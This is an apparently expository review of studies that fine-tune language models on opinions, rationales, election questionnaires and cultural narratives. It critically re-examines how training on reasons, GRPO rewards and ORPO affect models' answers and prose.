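Training on synthetic reasons made Llama's arguments fit its answers almost as well as GPT-4.1's did, but its choices on OpinionQA were slightly worse than after answer-only training. The model learned to justify an answer much better than it learned which answer to give. Its answer was wrong, in the sense that it differed from the group's most common answer, on 34.2% of items, while its reasons didn't match its answer on 5.4%. If the 1,000 items are typical, the model must have written a matching argument for a wrong answer at least 28.8% of the time.

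The prompt used to generate the synthetic reasons may have inflated their score. It required a conclusion at the end, so a reader could often find the answer in the last sentence without following the argument. The "human-written" explanations are much shorter and give a reader fewer clues to the answer, which may be why they scored lower even though they led to better choices.

### Why synthetic reasons gave worse choices

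In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the long synthetic rationales dilute the answer, leaving it too small a share of the loss. The "human-written" reasons are far shorter, and training on them did beat answer-only training. Zhang and colleagues did not test this hypothesis by giving the answer more weight.

Results from mathematics and general knowledge give it some support. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained five models on reasoning followed by an answer, with tags marking the start and end of each. They then trained the models further on the answer tokens alone, with the reasoning still visible as context. This extra stage raised every model's average score by 0.8 to 4.8 points out of 100, on a measure weighted 70% for accuracy and 30% for correct formatting. They did not give a comparison model the same amount of extra training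 on the full text, so some of the gain may come from training for longer.

The dilution argument explains the opinion results less well. If long rationales had left the model poorly trained on the final letter, the letter should often have failed to match the rationale. But on Value Kaleidoscope, the letter matched more often with the long synthetic rationales (89.6%) than with the short explanations (82.2%). On OpinionQA, there were few mismatches. Even if extra weight on the answer had fixed all of them, and every fix had turned a wrong answer into a right one, accuracy would have risen from 65.8% to 71.2%, enough to beat answer-only training but not reinforcement learning.

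The errors seem to arise earlier, while the model is writing its reasons. One likely cause is the mismatch Su and colleagues described between rationales written to fit a known answer and those the model writes for itself. Zhang and colleagues also sampled the models' responses with some randomness (temperature 0.7). If a rationale started by supporting the wrong answer, the model would usually have chosen the matching letter.

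Training on the same rationales in answer-first order would have helped separate these explanations. The answer would still be a small part of the loss, but the model would no longer generate its own rationale before choosing. Zhang and colleagues trained only in rationale-first order. They also had no control with shuffled rationales, so they can't tell how much of the benefit from the "human-written" rationales depends on their content.

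### Why rewarded reasons fit less well

Reinforcement learning gave the best choices but, on OpinionQA, the least consistent rationales. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the trained model's rationales cover several points of view, which makes its main position harder to find. They examined the Value Kaleidoscope rationales from which Claude had inferred a different answer than the model gave. Claude had picked "either" for 58.6% of them, although "either" is the correct answer for only 15.9% of the dataset. They also read 20 of these rationales, and all contained balancing phrases such as "on the other hand".

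The comparison with 15.9% makes the evidence look stronger than it is. There are three possible answers, so when the model answers "support" and Claude disagrees, Claude must have picked "oppose" or "either". A reader who chose between those two at random would pick "either" about half the time, and the observed 58.6% is not much higher. In the other 41.4% of mismatches, Claude found a definite side in the rationale, and the model had given a different answer.

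A bigger problem for this explanation is that training did not make the rationales less consistent on Value Kaleidoscope, the dataset where Zhang and colleagues looked for balanced reasoning. Consistency there was 77.1% before reinforcement learning and 77.3% after. It did drop on OpinionQA, from 79.1% to 70.3%, which is too large to be chance in samples of 1,000, but they did not analyse the rationales there. They also don't report how often balancing phrases appear in the rationales that Claude read correctly, or in the untrained model's rationales, so the model may have written this way from the start.

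One of Zhang and colleagues' examples suggests a simpler cause. The model judges the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves a group of people but kills one person, from the perspective of autonomy. It writes that the person who would die never consented, so there is a reason to oppose pulling the lever. It then concludes that "autonomy supports the situation, but with some reservations", and answers "oppose". Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of considering both sides, but the conclusion contradicts the answer, which is correct. The reward depended only on the answer, so nothing in training discouraged the contradiction.

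Their examples from OpinionQA are more coherent. On government assistance, the model writes as a liberal that everyone deserves a safety net, and picks more assistance. As a conservative, it writes that some people will always need help but that government's role should be limited, and picks less. These paragraphs are short pieces of opinion writing, so the consistency test comes close to measuring stance in prose. However, it doesn't check whether the side Claude found in the reasons was the group's side.

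The published accuracy and consistency figures give only a range for how often each model's reasons supported the group's answer on OpinionQA. The range is 60% to 71% of items for the model trained on synthetic rationales. It is 43% to 98% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, because a mismatch between reasons and answer could mean a right answer after bad reasons or a wrong answer after good ones. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the answers, but it may have made the reasons either better or worse at expressing the group's view.

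### Taking the group out of the prompt

Every prompt in the Columbia comparison named a perspective for the model to answer from. A model can do well on such a test by learning what each group tends to think and answering as instructed. Its own stance, the side it takes when the prompt doesn't name a perspective, could stay the same. The training data also give opposing answers to many of the same questions, so they don't push the model consistently towards one side.

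Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, left the group out of the prompt. They used OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with and without a college degree, had majorities on opposite sides of the answer scale. For the two parties, this left 200 questions. The researchers trained on 25 reworded versions of each of 100 questions and held out the other 100. The share of training answers that came from the Democratic majority ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

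They trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on the same questions and answers with and without reasons. For the supervised training, GPT-5.4 wrote the reasons after seeing the answer, as 60 to 120 words in the first person. Unlike the Columbia rationales, these were not supposed to reveal which option the person had chosen. Liu and colleagues also tried DPO and GRPO after supervised training, and they averaged the results over the different combinations. To measure the model's preference, they counted its matches with each group's majority answer:

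agreement = (matches with group 1) / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Models trained on bare answers exaggerated the imbalance of opinion in the data. When 60% of the answers were Democratic, for example, Llama-3.1 8B had a Democratic agreement score of 72% on the training questions in their original wording. When the answers included reasons, the scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. On held-out questions, both kinds of training shifted the models' choices towards the group that supplied more of the answers, but the shift was smaller with reasons.

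This result goes against the expectation that learning why an answer is right helps a model apply a stance to new questions. Although Liu and colleagues measured something closer to the model's own preference, their result agrees with the Columbia accuracy figures, where answers with synthetic reasons did slightly worse than answers alone.

Their results also weaken the dilution argument. In their supervised training the loss covered the question as well as the target text, so even a bare answer was a small fraction of the tokens, yet the models learned those answers more strongly than they needed to. Rationale tokens may not affect this learning in quite the same way as question tokens, because only a rationale can express the stance, but a model can evidently learn an answer that makes up a small share of the loss.

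Liu and colleagues measured how certain the models were of their answers with a confidence score that is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when it is spread evenly. After supervised training on an even mixture of the two groups' bare answers, confidence fell below 0.25. When the training answers included reasons, it stayed near 1 for every mixture. This suggests that the model had settled on a side by the time it finished its reasons, leaving little uncertainty about which letter to choose.

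The models trained with reasons also wrote reasons before choosing at test time, while the others answered immediately. The weaker preference could therefore come from what the model learned in training or from reasoning before it answers. Testing the same trained model both ways would separate these two effects, though a model trained only to give reasons first might do badly when it has to answer immediately.

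Neither team asked its models to write essays. Liu and colleagues' models wrote a paragraph of reasons before every choice, without being given a group to imitate, but the team scored only the option each model picked. Those paragraphs would have been a natural place to check whether the trained stance also appeared in prose.

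## Written arguments with a reward for the right answer

Liu and colleagues trained models on the majority views of large groups, while Berdoz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American voters. They chose separate models because they envision digital twins that could one day vote on a person's behalf. The prompt identifies the model only as the twin of a Swiss, German or US voter, so any difference between a Green candidate's model and a conservative's has to come from training.

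The Swiss answers come from smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. Each candidate answered the same 60 policy questions with yes or no. The researchers trained on 48 of these questions and held out 12, one from each topic. For the German parties, they trained on 646 to 760 Wahl-O-Mat positions per party and tested on 30 statements from EU&I, a separate questionnaire. The US answers come from the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), with 67 training questions and 12 test questions per person. The German and US answers can also be neutral.

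### The two stages

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on short arguments, each followed by an answer. It lasts for 800 updates of eight examples each. The second stage is another 800 updates with GRPO, in which the model writes eight responses to a question and a program scores each one:

R = 0.25 · (number of correct tags) − 0.01 · |L − L*| + 1 · (1 if the answer matches the person's, otherwise 0)

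Four tags mark where the reasoning and the answer begin and end, and perfect formatting earns 1 point. L is the length of the reasoning in tokens, and L* is the length the researchers want. A right answer also earns 1 point, but a model loses that point if its reasoning is 100 tokens longer or shorter than L*.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, calls a response's score relative to its group the "advantage" and assigns the same advantage to every token in the response. Suppose all eight responses have perfect tags and three reach the right answer, but one of those three runs 120 tokens over the target length. The average reward is 1.14 and the standard deviation is 0.44.

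| Responses | Answer | Tokens off target | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 10 | 1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.9 | +1.73 |
| 1 | right | 120 | 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8 | −0.76 |
| 5 | wrong | 10 | 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | −0.54 |

Training makes the two short right responses more likely and the other six less likely. The likelihood of the long one falls the most, even though its answer is correct.

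Because of the length term, the model still learns from a group of responses that all give the same answer. If all eight answers are right, and half the responses are 5 tokens off the target length and half are 15 off, the rewards are 1.95 and 1.85. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation turns that gap into advantages of +1 and −1. So once a model reliably answers a training question correctly, the reward mostly trains the length of its reasoning. Berdoz and colleagues also switched off GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

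### What the supervised models learned from

For the Swiss and US models, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the arguments. The researchers told it that it was a politician in Switzerland or a voter in the USA and asked for three to five concise arguments for or against each proposal. They generated arguments for both sides and trained on them together with each person's real answers, so a candidate's yes was presumably paired with the arguments in favour.

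The prompt contains nothing about the person, so a socialist and a nationalist who both said yes to a question would have received arguments from the same pool, whatever their actual reasons. Their models could differ only because of the questions they answered differently.

The German models learned from the parties' own Wahl-O-Mat comments. These comments have been part of the questionnaire since 2009, according to *Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*, a history by bpb, the civic education agency that runs the Wahl-O-Mat. The German models also had about ten times as many training questions as the others, so the results can't show whether models learn more from real reasons than from synthetic ones.

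None of the supervised training used bare answers. Berdoz and colleagues showed untrained models a person's bare answers in the prompt (in-context learning). They also tried ORPO, a method similar to DPO, with the settings of an earlier model trained on Swiss candidates' comments. Neither is a substitute for fine-tuning on the same answers without the arguments.

On their project page, Berdoz and colleagues conclude that reasoning trained through reinforcement learning improves on prompting and on supervised baselines. But the supervised models also reason before answering, so the comparison can show how much a reward adds to training on written arguments, and how much a first stage of written arguments adds to the reward. It can't show how much the arguments add to training on the answers alone, because the first stage teaches both at once, and a first stage on bare answers might have worked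 just as well.

A later study by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, comes closer to the missing comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer Pew questions as individual respondents, with each respondent's age, party, religion and other characteristics in the prompt. They trained one version to match the answer shares of demographic groups, and it answered directly. They trained another to reason before answering, first on its own reasoning from attempts that had reached the respondent's answer, then through GRPO with a reward for matching that answer. On held-out questions, the reasoning version was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 45.9% for the direct version and 51.5% for the untrained model, which also reasoned.

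Most of that gap could come from the training targets. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, a model that answers yes and no in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always says yes is right 60% of the time. Ma and colleagues note that rewards for exact matches push a model towards the most frequent answer. Their two versions also differ in starting point, prompt and training schedule, and Ma and colleagues describe the result as a comparison between families of methods.

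### The scores

Berdoz and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each answer option. An option's F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. Like balanced accuracy, macro-F1 gives every option equal weight. Random guessing scores 50 on the Swiss data and about 33 on the other two datasets. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and two existing reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and Magistral 24B.

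| Model | Training | Swiss candidates | German parties | US voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written arguments | 63.44 | 48.95 | 42.77 |
| | GRPO alone | 55.14 | 37.29 | 34.55 |
| | Both | 66.88 | 52.53 | 40.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | Written arguments | 61.08 | 42.91 | 35.14 |
| | GRPO alone | 60.64 | 31.42 | 31.47 |
| | Both | 65.11 | 49.38 | 38.44 |
| Magistral 24B | Written arguments | 67.63 | 51.86 | 39.15 |
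| | GRPO alone | 60.56 | 51.00 | 43.79 |
| | Both | 70.73 | 53.21 | 45.43 |

Adding the reward stage after training on written arguments raised eight of the nine scores by 1.4 to 6.5 points. The ninth, for Llama on the US data, fell from 42.77 to 40.66. Columbia's reinforcement learning also beat its supervised training on synthetic reasons, but the ETH result may simply be due to more training, since models trained in both stages had twice as many updates.

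The gains are also less certain than they look. Four of the eight stay statistically significant after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. But those tests compare eight rounds of sampled answers from the same trained models, so they measure only the randomness of sampling, not how the scores would change with another training run or different test questions. Each Swiss candidate has only 12 test questions.

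Starting with written arguments helped in all nine cases, by 1.6 to 18 points over GRPO alone. Much of the gain seems to come from a better balance between yes and no answers. On the Swiss data, Llama's accuracy was almost the same with written arguments (67.2%) as with GRPO alone (66.4%), but the macro-F1 scores differed by more than eight points. This happens when a model overuses the more common answer. On the German test, always giving a party's most common training answer would be right about 61% of the time, judging by the published answer counts, and Llama with GRPO alone was right 60.6% of the time. The learning rate for GRPO was also a tenth of the rate for supervised training, so GRPO alone may have been too little training to change the model much.

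The in-context results support the same conclusion. On the Swiss questions, Llama without fine-tuning scored 55.97 with the candidate's bare answers in its prompt, slightly higher than Llama after GRPO alone. On the German and US questions, the same method scored below random guessing.

### Neutral answers

Llama's lower score on the US data looks different when the neutral answers are taken out.

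| Llama 3.1 8B, US voters | Written arguments | GRPO alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 42.77 | 34.55 | 40.66 |
| Accuracy, all test items | 58.8% | 52.4% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy, without neutral items | 62.5% | 64.2% | 71.4% |

Adding the reward made Llama about nine percentage points more accurate on items where the person had taken a side. Overall accuracy barely changed, so losses on the neutral items must have nearly cancelled this gain. A regression in the paper implies that about 22% of the US test answers were neutral. If so, Llama got roughly 45% of the neutral items right after training on written arguments alone and roughly 15% with the reward added. These are rough estimates because the published accuracies are averages over people with different numbers of neutral answers.

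So the reward trained the model to take a side rather than answer "neutral". Qwen3 and Magistral also became more accurate on the non-neutral US items, by 13 and 7 points. But in the Columbia study, reinforcement learning made Llama better at recognising Value Kaleidoscope items where a value could support either side. That training set had 174,000 items. With only 67 answers, it is hard to learn when one particular American says "neutral".

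The written arguments may have contributed to the problem. Berdoz and colleagues asked for arguments for and against, and neither kind gives an obvious reason to stay neutral. The "neutral" category also includes some definite opinions. One ANES question asks how often women who demand equality are actually seeking special favours. The researchers turned it into a yes-or-no statement and counted "about half the time" as neutral, although that answer is a definite and rather critical opinion. When they recoded the answers so that any frequency above "never" meant yes, Llama's score rose from about 41 to 45, mostly because fewer answers were neutral.

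Neutral answers also pull down the German scores, even though only about one test answer in 30 is neutral. (The headings for "neutral" and "no" appear to be swapped in the paper's table, as its accuracies fit only this reading.) A model that never gets a neutral item right scores zero on one of the three answers that macro-F1 averages. If it scores 79 on each of the other two, its macro-F1 is 52.7, almost exactly the 52.53 that Llama got after both stages. Llama's accuracy on the non-neutral German items was 78%, so the twins predict the parties' positions better than its macro-F1 suggests.

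### Left and right

The models learned left-wing positions better than right-wing ones, most clearly on the Swiss data. Chatbots often lean left, so the right-wing twins might have had further to move. Berdoz and colleagues tested this by reversing every Swiss candidate's answers and training Llama again, which in effect turns a right-wing candidate into a left-wing one. Scores improved for right-wing candidates and fell on average for the others. But the reversed right-wing candidates still didn't reach the left-wing candidates' original scores. If the model's starting bias were the only cause, they should have nearly matched them. The researchers suggest that left-wing sets of answers may be inherently easier to learn.

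A test of rationales that trains a model towards only one side could therefore give a misleading result, because a gain might reflect how easy that side is for the model and have little to do with the rationales. In the German data, more training questions improved results for every party except the liberal FDP. The far-right AfD gained most, which Berdoz and colleagues attribute to its positions being the furthest from the model's own.

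### What the models wrote

Berdoz and colleagues didn't score the reasoning, but they print a few examples. One comes from a Llama model trained on a right-wing American. The question is whether unequal chances in life are "not really that big a problem". The untrained model's answer is no, on the grounds that everyone deserves an equal shot, whoever their parents are. The trained model's answer is yes, on the grounds that some inequality is inevitable and gives people an incentive to work hard, as long as everyone has the basic necessities and opportunities to improve themselves.

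The researchers point out that both answers appeal to equal opportunity but frame it differently. The trained model's argument supports the other side, though on a quick reading the model might seem to have kept its old values and learned to defend a new answer. In the first answer, unequal chances are unfair and the government or society should correct them. In the second, they are useful, and equal opportunity means only a minimum that everyone should have. The appeal to opportunity there is a concession, and a reader who saw only the second paragraph could easily guess which answer the model chose.

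This is a single example, chosen for illustration, and the model wrote it in the format used in its training. It would also be stronger evidence if it answered one of the 12 held-out questions rather than one of the 67 training questions, where the model might be repeating an argument it had learned.

Other examples pair a stance with reasons that seem unrealistic or irrelevant. A model of a left-wing Swiss politician generates an argument against new nuclear power plants on the grounds that someone might divert their materials into weapons. The answer follows from the argument, but Berdoz and colleagues doubt that anyone would make that argument in the Swiss debate. Another model, asked whether legalising same-sex marriage is a good thing, generates a statement that the equality of gay and straight couples should need no further debate, then a call for more prostitution-free areas to protect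 the neighbourhood, and finally the answer yes. The researchers suspect that the word "sex" triggered the call for prostitution-free areas. The model may have reproduced part of a comment it had learned for another question, and its answer would still have been rewarded as correct.

Reciting can also work. The model of Germany's Social Democrats (SPD) defends social spending by citing free childcare for children up to the age of ten, probably from the party's own comments. The paragraph takes the right side and includes part of the party's programme. A model trained on answers alone would have had to get such details from elsewhere.

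Berdoz and colleagues say that the reasoning is usually coherent and implies the final answer. They also report that a model may argue in line with its person on one topic but not on others, though they don't say how often. One would expect this if the way of arguing carried over to every topic but the stance carried over only to some. All the printed examples, including the one about prostitution, have the same brief, assured manner. But a model can also fail on a topic because nothing in 48 or 67 answers shows what the person thinks about it, in which case no kind of training would help.

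### Arguments from the other camp

In another experiment, Berdoz and colleagues changed the arguments but kept the answers the same. They had Llama 3.3 70B write two new sets of arguments about the Swiss questions, one progressive and one conservative. As before, each set contains arguments both for and against every proposal. For example, a left-wing candidate who wants more money for renewable energy answers yes in both sets, but the argument might be about protecting the climate in the progressive set and about depending less on foreign fuel in the conservative set (both arguments are invented here).

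The researchers trained Llama on each set of arguments and then with the usual reward. Progressive arguments made the right-wing candidates' models much worse at predicting held-out answers and had inconsistent effects on the left-wing ones. Conservative arguments made the left-wing candidates' models worse, but by a smaller amount, and did not consistently help the right-wing ones.

This is good evidence that the content of a rationale matters. If rationales helped only as extra text, which camp they came from shouldn't matter much, yet the progressive and conservative sets harmed different people. The comparison with the original arguments is harder to interpret because another model wrote those, and wrote several per request. Comparing the progressive and conservative sets with each other avoids that problem.

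The cause of the harm is less clear. The models may have learned the ideology of the arguments and applied it to new questions, a form of stance transfer from reasons to choices. But then progressive arguments should have helped the left-wing models, and they didn't reliably do so. Alternatively, the mismatched arguments may have been poor. A progressive case for lower taxes or stricter border controls is likely to be strained, and might even read as a case against them. Training on many such arguments would weaken the link between an argument and its answer, so the model would make more mistakes without becoming more progressive.

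Berdoz and colleagues also placed the candidates and their twins on a two-dimensional political map, where the biased arguments again mainly shifted the twins of the opposing camp. The twins may have picked up the arguments' ideology, but mistakes in random directions would also pull a twin away from its candidate and towards the middle. Counting the errors question by question would help distinguish the two explanations. If the right-wing twins had picked up the ideology of the progressive arguments, their new errors should be mostly left-wing answers.

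All of these models went through 800 updates of GRPO, which rewarded them for matching the candidates' true answers. Whatever the cause, the ones that had started with the other camp's arguments still predicted their candidates less well.

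## Candidates' comments and cultural narratives as training text

A language model wrote the arguments that the Swiss digital twins learned from, although many Swiss candidates have explained their positions themselves. Smartvote lets candidates add a comment to each yes-or-no answer. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on about 100,000 of these comments. The models they compared it with, such as ChatGPT 3.5, are long out of date, but the data are still unusual because the people who held the opinions also wrote the reasons.

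### Comments without the answers

The comments cover about 200 questions from the national elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023. Some comments make the candidate's answer obvious. One candidate, asked about more funding for health insurance subsidies, began with "yes" and called for much higher spending against poverty. Another, asked about cutting welfare benefits for large families, wrote only that each family's circumstances matter, which fits either answer. Stammbach and colleagues used the comment as the training target and left out the yes or no, so the model could learn a candidate's answer only where the comment revealed it.

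Each prompt names a party and a language and asks for an opinion on an issue. This approach, called conditional generation, trains one model to write for every party. As with the Columbia models, the model's own stance may stay the same.

The training set had 92,986 comments on 203 issues. The researchers held out another 14 issues, all new in the 2023 election.

They trained with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which uses pairs of texts. The preferred text is a comment from the party in the prompt. The rejected text is a comment on the same issue, in the same language, from a candidate of another party. The loss has two parts:

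L = L_SFT + λ · L_OR, where L_OR = log(1 + odds of the rejected text / odds of the preferred text)

The first part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred comment, and λ sets the weight of the second part, L_OR. The odds of a text are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability averaged per token. If both comments have a p of 0.3, L_OR is 0.69. If training raises the preferred comment's p to 0.4 and lowers the rejected one's to 0.2, L_OR falls to 0.32.

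The supervised part mostly teaches the model how Swiss candidates write, which varies little between parties. The second part concentrates on what distinguishes one party from another. But party predicts stance only roughly. Social Democrats and Greens often take the same side, and when they do, the loss makes an argument for the party's own position less likely. Stammbach and colleagues got promising results in a preliminary experiment that grouped comments by side, for or against, instead of by party, but they did not fully evaluate that version.

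### Judging the generated comments

On the held-out question of whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, ChatGPT generated a yes for all four major parties in nearly the same words. The ORPO model generated a different reply for each party. Its reply for the centre-left SP was that equal opportunities are the foundation of the state. For the right-wing SVP, the reply was that supporting low-achieving pupils is not the solution. For the centre-right FDP, it was that the cantons are responsible for schools, which implies a no.

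Held-out issues matter here because a model can express the right stance by repeating its training text. *CommunityLM* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that trained one GPT-2 model on Republicans' tweets and another on Democrats' tweets, then prompted both with the openings of sentences about survey topics. For one type of opening, 65% of the tweets generated by the Republican model and 70% of those generated by the Democratic model already appeared in the training data.

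The first of Stammbach and colleagues' two automatic measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The ORPO model's replies for different parties had an average similarity of 0.24, about half that of ChatGPT's. The parties' replies therefore used different words, but they did not necessarily take different sides. The opposing answers "Yes, the state should pay" and "No, the state should not pay" have a similarity of 0.57, while two arguments for the same side can have almost no words in common.

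The other measure, MAUVE, estimates how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. Higher scores mean a closer match.

| Model | MAUVE, held-out issues |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, untrained | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, supervised fine-tuning on comments | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 with example comments in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.64 |

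MAUVE responds to length and tone as well as content. ChatGPT with a few examples in its prompt scored higher than Llama did after supervised training on the full set of comments, so part of the score probably reflects how much a reply sounds like a smartvote comment. The same problem affects *ParliaBench* (2025), which scores how well generated British parliamentary speeches fit a party. Models learned the parties' language where the training data contained clear stylistic signals, but a speech can sound Conservative and still support a Labour bill.

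Only the human evaluation tested stance directly. A Swiss political science graduate compared pairs of replies from four models, with real comments for reference, and chose the one closer to the party's position. The graduate chose the ORPO model's reply about 60% of the time. The researchers and the mayor of a Swiss city also judged 40 items, and their agreement with the graduate was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Excluding ties raised kappa to 0.84.

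The reasons for the choices make this result look weaker. Excluding ties, the ORPO model won 21 of the 35 comparisons (60%) in which one reply was rejected as inaccurate. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in six. The model won only 44% of another 27 comparisons, in which one reply was rejected as less nuanced. Its advantage was clearer where the graduate felt confident about the party's position. So the comments probably carried party stances into prose on new issues, but the evidence comes from 14 issues and a small number of judgements.

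### The same method on yes-or-no questions

Berdoz and colleagues later compared their digital twins with an ORPO baseline that used the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) from the comment study. The baseline's macro-F1 scores were poor.

| Data | Random guessing | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Magistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss candidates | 50.00 | 43.53 | 23.87 | 23.31 |
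| German parties | 33.33 | 43.29 | 25.25 | 24.73 |
| US voters | 33.33 | 34.84 | 26.95 | 24.25 |

The scores in the two studies may have a simpler explanation than ORPO teaching a model to write like a party without making its choices match the party's.

Llama answered 59.2% of the Swiss questions correctly, despite its macro-F1 of 43.53. Always giving a candidate's most common training answer scores 37.43 on macro-F1, which with two options corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%. Llama was about as accurate as this baseline, which doesn't depend on the question, and its low macro-F1 suggests that it gave one answer far too often.

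Qwen3 and Magistral answered only 39% and 36% of the Swiss questions correctly, clearly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Such scores could come from answers in the wrong format or from giving the same letter regardless of the candidate. Berdoz and colleagues don't report how many answers were unusable. The models are unlikely to have learned the opposite of the candidates' opinions.

The training data were also very different. Stammbach and colleagues trained one model on 203 issues, with human comments and the party's name in the prompt. Each Swiss twin was trained on only one candidate's 48 answers, and its prompt didn't name a party. Berdoz and colleagues don't describe the preferred and rejected texts they used for ORPO, so it isn't clear whether the Swiss models were trained on any human comments.

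Settings that suit a large dataset can fail on a small one. With eight examples per update, one pass through 92,986 comments gives about 11,600 updates, while one pass through 48 questions, with one pair each, gives six. The published settings for the twins don't include the number of ORPO updates, so too few updates is only one possible cause.

The other results fit this explanation better than the idea that training on prose doesn't affect choices. Llama scored ten points above random guessing on the much larger German dataset. On the Swiss questions, supervised training on written arguments put Llama about 20 points above ORPO, so learning from arguments doesn't in itself prevent a model from choosing well. The ORPO baseline mainly shows that a method and its settings worked badly when applied to different data.

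To find a model whose prose fits a group's views but whose choices don't, researchers would have to test both. Stammbach and colleagues gave the smartvote questionnaire to ChatGPT, whose answers were closest to those of Green Liberal candidates, but they report no questionnaire results for their trained model. Berdoz and colleagues tested the ORPO twins' choices but did not score their prose. The code and data for the comment study are public, so someone could retrain that model, ask it for a yes or no on the 14 held-out issues, and compare its answers with those of each party's candidates.

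Generated prose can contain information about choices. Helm, Chen and colleagues, in *Toward A Digital Twin of U.S. Congress*, gave a language model the tweets of individual members of Congress and used the tweets it generated to predict roll-call votes. Because the predictions are based on the generated tweets, they don't show how the model would answer if asked to vote.

### Stories added to survey answers

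*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds other text to answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures, defined by language and region. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that turns the same underlying model into, say, a Korean or a Turkish version.

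The two additions were the Wikipedia article about each culture and *NormAd* (2024), a dataset of short stories about etiquette in different countries. *NormAd* was designed to test whether a model can judge a character's behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral, given either the country alone or the country and a relevant value or rule. Adilazuarda and colleagues used the stories as training text, together with background on the country's etiquette, the rule behind each story and an explanation.

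They tested the adapters on 59 datasets with more than 68,000 texts, many from social media. The model usually had to decide whether a text was offensive or hateful, though a few datasets were about spam. The researchers call this free-form generation, but the prompts asked for a label without an explanation, and the published code limits answers to 25 tokens. The results are therefore about choosing a label and don't directly show whether a stance carries over into essays.

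If adapters capture cultural differences, the Korean one should do best on Korean texts and the Turkish one on Turkish texts. Adilazuarda and colleagues measure this with a cultural distinctiveness score, C-DIST:

C-DIST = (1/n) · Σ_i (M_ii / max_j M_ji)

Here n is the number of cultures, and M_ij is the F1 score of culture i's adapter on culture j's test. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on the Korean test and the best adapter scores 40, Korea's ratio is 0.75. C-DIST is the average of these ratios across cultures, and it reaches 1 when every culture's own adapter has the top score on that culture's test.

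The table gives C-DIST for each model, with the average F1 score on the tests in brackets.

| Training text | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 (29.6) | 0.81 (39.2) | 0.92 (48.1) |
| Stories | 0.85 (38.4) | 0.79 (37.1) | 0.91 (48.3) |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 (31.2) | 0.80 (37.3) | 0.90 (46.0) |
| Survey and stories | 0.89 (40.9) | 0.83 (40.0) | 0.94 (47.7) |
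| Survey, Wikipedia and stories | 0.76 (38.2) | 0.73 (37.9) | 0.86 (44.1) |

Adding stories to the survey answers raised C-DIST substantially for Llama but by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia as well lowered Llama's score back to 0.76 and left Gemma and Qwen below their scores with survey answers alone. Only stories without Wikipedia improved distinctiveness for all three models, although Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently improve it. Fine-tuning also made Gemma and Qwen worse at the task. Their average F1 scores before fine-tuning were 40.4 and 49.1, higher than in any row of the table.

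### Distinct cultures or better-formed answers

C-DIST can be high even when the adapters are alike. If all ten were identical, each would tie for the best score on its own culture's test, and C-DIST would be a perfect 1. Interpreting C-DIST therefore requires comparing it with how well the adapters do on other cultures' tests.

In the published scores for Llama, adapters trained on survey answers alone averaged 76% of the best score on their own culture's test and 72% on other cultures' tests. With stories added, the figures were 89% and 81%. (These averages require rescaling two columns of the published table, because their highest value isn't 1.) The advantage on an adapter's own culture grew from four points to eight, so the stories may have made the adapters somewhat more distinct. But C-DIST also rose on other cultures' tests, by about two thirds as much.

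The rankings don't suggest much specialisation either. Among the adapters trained on survey answers alone, the Spanish one scored best on eight of the ten tests, including Arabic and Bengali. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters came first on their own culture's test. With stories added to the training data, only the Spanish adapter did.

Some of the improvement from training had little to do with culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues counted invalid answers, such as repeating the post or the question instead of choosing a label. Survey training cut these from 20.1% to 14.7% in the base version of Llama, while its average F1 score rose from 23.8 to 27.2. They conclude that the survey data made the model better at following instructions, but not necessarily at understanding cultural values.

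In the instruction-tuned Llama, the version in the table, adding the stories to the survey answers reduced invalid answers only from 10.8% to 8.9%. That drop seems too small to explain most of the 11-point rise in F1. The model could still have improved at the task in a general way, for example by learning to recognise rude behaviour anywhere.

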